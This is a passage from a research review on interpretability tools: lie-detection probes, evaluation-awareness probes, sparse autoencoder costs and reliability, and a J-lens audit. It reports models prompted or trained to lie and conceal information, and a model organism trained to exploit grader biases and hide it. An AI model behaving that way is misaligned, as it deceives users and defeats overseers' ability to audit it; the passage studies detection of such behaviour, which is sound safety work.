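| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
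| 129,776 honest and dishonest chat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements in a chat, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The choice of training examples mattered more than their number. The probe made from a single question needs the least data but is nearly useless here. The probe with 129,776 responses did well on both role-play tests, but its AUC of 0.032 on the formatting test means it ranked the obedient answer higher 96.8% of the time. In the last row, von Klinski and colleagues' own probe uses short, simple statements, but its training data includes true answers that break an instruction.

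The perfect 1.000 is partly a result of the training data, which the researchers designed to remove this shortcut. The role-play scores are better evidence, although the true answers there also go against the prompt, as some do in training. Other shortcuts probably remain, since the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones but had an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

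A probe can have an AUC far below 0.5 even when the model still represents the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how this can happen. If the model is always honest in the training data, "true" and "what the model is supposed to say" have identical labels. The probe may learn the second, and its ranking then reverses when the model is supposed to lie. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts, testing one fixed direction across all conditions, and reporting its results beside those of probes refitted for each condition. If the fixed direction fails but a refitted probe succeeds, the information is still present along a different direction.

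In other recent tests, probes also transferred only partly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on lies told to please the user and on tests that reverse which answer the user expects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different types of deception, based on ten datasets and Gemma 2 9B. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead trained probes on 163,016 varied transcripts and reports that they detect sabotage and deception effectively. However, almost all of those transcripts come from models other than the ones probed, and only 5.5% contain reasoning.

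### A threshold error and 31 new models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The original probe had caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing dataset while supposedly flagging only 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. When they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2%.

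The error is in the threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed, which gives long responses more weight. Suppose 98 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 5. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score above 0, so the code would set the threshold at 0, and the probe would flag 2% of ordinary responses instead of 1%. It would also catch lies that score 3, which a correct threshold would miss. The error doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how responses are ranked.

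Cooney and colleagues also trained this kind of probe on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They tested it on about 5,000 honest answers and lies that the models gave after various prompts. The median balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, was 0.84. The finding that such probes can detect prompted lies therefore holds for many new models. Training the probes on more varied data didn't improve the median, which was 0.81.

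The results were much worse on 13 model organisms trained to hide something, such as their assumption that the user is female. Cooney and colleagues checked the models' reasoning to confirm that the models had the information they were denying.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
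| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the "Did you lie?" probe keeps more of its signal than the older probe. Balanced accuracy supports this, but the two probes have the same AUC. The older probe's AUC of 0.75 and balanced accuracy of 0.52 suggest that it still ranks many lies above honest answers but that its threshold is wrong for these models. A few labelled examples from each model might be enough to correct the threshold, though neither probe would be reliable even then.

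Wrong labels can limit a replication too. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check one published dataset, it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples marked as lies. If the key is wrong, some of those "lies" are correct answers, and even a perfect probe would score poorly.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes on the same benchmarks as the J-lens. These probes also came from the model before it had learned to print §. The best probe, a difference of means between reasoning that mentioned being tested and reasoning that didn't, had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.717 for the best J-lens word list. The weakest of the probes trained on reasoning was a softmax classifier, at 0.477, so the more elaborate training didn't clearly help here.

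The best probe reached 0.794 on real user conversations and 0.850 on reasoning tasks, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on the two benchmarks made to study evaluation awareness, a split that the median hides. On the reasoning tasks, the first word is nearly enough to identify the label, so the user conversations are the only clear success.

The four probes made by contrasting evaluation prompts with deployment prompts did worse, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. This is evidence that they don't transfer to a model that reacts mainly to exam-like questions. All the results come from a single model organism, so these probes could still work on models that recognize tests by other cues.

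## Cheaper sparse autoencoders and explanation scores

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can spend less on training its dictionary or on describing the directions in it, and either saving can change a study's conclusions.

### Training a dictionary and describing it

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from a sum of directions d:

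x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b

A feature is one of these directions together with the encoder's rule for when it is active. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the numbers at zero. The newer TopK version drops the second term and keeps only the k largest numbers for each activation.

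*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each run used 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, so covering all 26 layers would take about 13 days. Fitting a J-lens on 1,000 prompts would take backward passes over about 295 million tokens and would cover every layer.

The features in the dictionary then need descriptions, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) generates with language models. One model, the explainer, reads 40 short passages in which a feature is active and writes a brief description. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text. The better the predictions, the higher the description's score.

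They estimate that describing a million features costs $200. This is probably too low, because at the price per token in their scoring estimates, just reading 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature would cost about $440 per million features. Scoring costs far more than either figure. Detection, the cheapest of the three main scores, costs almost $5,900 per million features.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

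Simulation is the oldest of the three. The scorer uses the description to predict how strongly the feature is active at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the description is "percent signs" and the passage is "Sales rose 5% in May", a good scorer predicts a high value at "%" and zero everywhere else.

In detection, the scorer only has to decide whether a passage as a whole activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right, as a mark on "%" would be but one on "May" would not. Both methods also use passages in which the feature is inactive, which simulation traditionally leaves out.

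The table gives the estimated costs for 100 passages per feature.

| Score | Tokens read per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

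With Llama, simulating all tokens at once costs five to six times as much as detection or fuzzing. It also requires the model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which the providers of the best closed models don't supply. Simulating one token at a time doesn't need these probabilities but costs about 30 times as much.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 descriptions. The rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing matches simulation more closely because it also tests whether the description picks out the right tokens.

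The lower figure doesn't show that detection is a worse score, because simulation is also an imperfect measure. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. With so few descriptions, each figure has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the order is uncertain. But there is no sign that simulation, which is more expensive, agrees more closely with human judgment.

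Different scoring methods can give very different results for the same feature. One description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", got 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identifies the right kind of word but is too vague about the contexts in which the feature is active. A description of web addresses with query parameters got 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which parts of each address activate the feature. A study that switches from simulation to the cheaper fuzzing method therefore also changes what it measures.

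The explainer's description also depends on which passages it is given. Given the passages with the strongest activations for one feature, the explainer described buffers as things that separate or protect. Given passages from the whole range of activations, it wrote a broader description that included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature about food, the explainer wrote a worse description from the broader sample, and accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54. A researcher who uses only the strongest examples to both write and score descriptions would not notice that the buffer description is too narrow.

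### Repeating the same score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how much a feature's score changes when researchers repeat the procedure with one thing altered. They used about 250 features each from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

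An ICC of 1 means every feature gets the same score each time, and 0 means the differences between features are all noise. The researchers count 0.75 or more as good. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
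| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

van der Ben and colleagues consider detection the most stable score overall and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Fuzzing's weakness is that its scores change when a description is merely reworded. On a new draw of passages from the same corpus, however, fuzzing was the steadiest of the three, and none was good. The ten best features in one draw had little or no more overlap with the ten best in another than chance would produce, except with fuzzing.

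Averaging over several draws would help. If r is the ICC for one draw, the ICC for the average of n independent draws is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Detection had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, so reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. The extra draws would more than use up the saving over the faster form of simulation. Switching to simulation wouldn't solve the problem, since its ICC was about zero.

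The results are less worrying for averages over many features. Mean detection scores on Pythia ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, one of which was computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparisons of SAE designs across papers may reflect differences in procedure, because procedure accounted for more of the variance than design did. However, much of that variance is noise in individual feature scores, and it largely cancels in a mean over 250 features. A difference of 0.02 between two papers that used different text is too small to interpret, but the same difference within one study that used the same text could be real. The noise remains a problem for anyone who uses individual scores to pick the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study.

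### Neurons and ordinary probes instead of SAEs

Researchers can avoid both costs if a simpler tool leads to the same conclusions. Besides its circuit comparisons, the MIB benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests how well different kinds of features locate a variable inside a model.

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter printed there. To test this, the researchers replace the values of the features that supposedly store the position with those from another prompt. If the right answer was third in the original prompt and second in the other one, the model should give the second letter. The score is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted output. The table gives some results for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Neurons" here means the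 individual numbers in the residual-stream vector.

| Features | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 56% (76%) | 89% (100%) | 63% (65%) |
| Principal components | 55% (74%) | 63% (79%) | 63% (65%) |
| SAE features | 48% (57%) | 76% (89%) | 64% (70%) |
| Directions trained for the variable | 79% (96%) | 95% (100%) | 75% (84%) |

SAE features did no better than neurons, which need no dictionary, on most variables. The continent is one of the few exceptions. The trained directions did best, but they are the only features that training fitted to the variable itself. For the other three kinds, training only selected which existing features to replace.

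Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, asked the same question about probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, including logistic regression and a multilayer network.

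The researchers imagined someone who picks the best method for each dataset on separate validation data, and checked whether this person would get better test scores with SAE probes among the options. They did this because comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the test data would favor whichever side had more variants. With plenty of balanced data, the person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would fall slightly. An extra option can lower the average because a probe may score best on the validation data by chance.

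Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal in size. In head-to-head comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better than SAE probes when some of the labels were wrong, and also on eight datasets where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language. SAE features had seemed more likely to help when data are poor, since a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers.

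The readable features did help diagnose the probes. One probe for sentences that mention a living room used eight features, one of which responded to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the changed test data by 0.024, and by 0.052 on another task. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found simple ways to get similar insights into their datasets without an SAE.

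Both studies began with a concept the researchers could already name. They are good evidence that an SAE isn't needed to locate or detect such a concept, but they don't test whether an SAE can find one that nobody was looking for.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

If SAEs are mainly for discovery, it matters whether two training runs find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a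 cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had poor descriptions, but some did not. For example, a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a detection score of 0.865, and its closest partner in the other SAE was unrelated. So if one SAE has no feature for a concept, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

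Saving compute by training for less time lowered the overlap, but using smaller dictionaries raised it. Standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. These differences may partly explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used small standard SAEs, found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Training SAEs from the same seed can also make their features agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Features in neighboring layers of that collection may therefore be similar partly because of the shared starting weights, so their similarity isn't a proper noise floor.

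A follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the disagreement matters less than the percentages imply. It compared SAEs across many seeds, models and dictionary sizes. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

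They also argue that unstable features can describe a stable structure in different ways. Suppose one SAE uses the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Each set consists of three orthogonal unit vectors, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any vector in the other, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs would share no features. A change of seed would therefore invalidate a claim about one of the directions but not a claim about the whole space. Researchers whose result depends on a single feature can check it by training a second SAE, which doubles the training compute.

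### Good scores from untrained models

A feature can have an accurate description and still reveal nothing the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the resulting features had fuzzing scores similar to those of features from the trained models.

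As with probes on untrained models, each token's consistent vector is enough for this. An SAE can find a feature that is active on the word "the", and that feature is easy to describe and predict. When each token instead got a new random vector every time it occurred, fuzzing scores fell almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomized models when they measured whether each feature was active on one token or many. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in the randomized models they stayed tied to one or a few. Reporting this measure beside the fuzzing score takes almost no extra work, since it uses the passages already collected for the descriptions. But it measures abstraction only indirectly, because a feature can respond to many unrelated tokens.

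When Paulo and colleagues scored an untrained SAE on a trained model, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for trained SAEs. Fuzzing scores can therefore distinguish a useless SAE from one that captures regularities in the activations, but they don't show whether those regularities come from the model's training or from the text.

Korznikov and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which the model was trained but the SAEs were partly random. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In the table, explained variance is for one SAE design and the other two scores are for another. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only one feature. The editing score measures how well changing features alters one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

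| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The probing score barely differs between trained and random features, perhaps because, with tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. Full training clearly changed the other two scores.

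The paper's headline comparison is closer, with 0.87 against 0.90 for description scores and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. It uses a third baseline, whose decoder directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. This is a weaker constraint than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can be written as

0.8 × starting direction + 0.6 × another direction

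where training is free to choose the other direction. A feature could therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept that it had learned entirely from the data. The result shows that SAEs don't need to move far from their random start to score well, but not that random features would do equally well.

Tests on artificial data, where the right features are known, support the broader warning. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. All four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method.

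### Looking for a planted objective with the J-lens

The J-lens doesn't need descriptions written for its directions, because each one already corresponds to a word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test that matters for auditors, who look for hidden objectives in a model. The test model had learned in training to exploit supposed biases in the systems that graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users.

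The researchers read the J-lens at the start of the model's answers and counted how often "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the workspace layers. Both appeared consistently, even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, which requires no fitting, showed neither word in the model with the objective, so in this case it missed something that fitting the Jacobian revealed.

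But the researchers knew the objective, so they knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would see those words among ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt", and might overlook them. An SAE could also represent the objective with a feature that takes a whole phrase to describe, which a lens limited to single tokens can't do. A fair comparison of the two tools must hide the objective from the auditor but not from the grader. This is possible with a planted objective because the grader can be told what it is. In an ordinary model nobody knows the right answer, so a grader can judge only whether the auditor's report is plausible.
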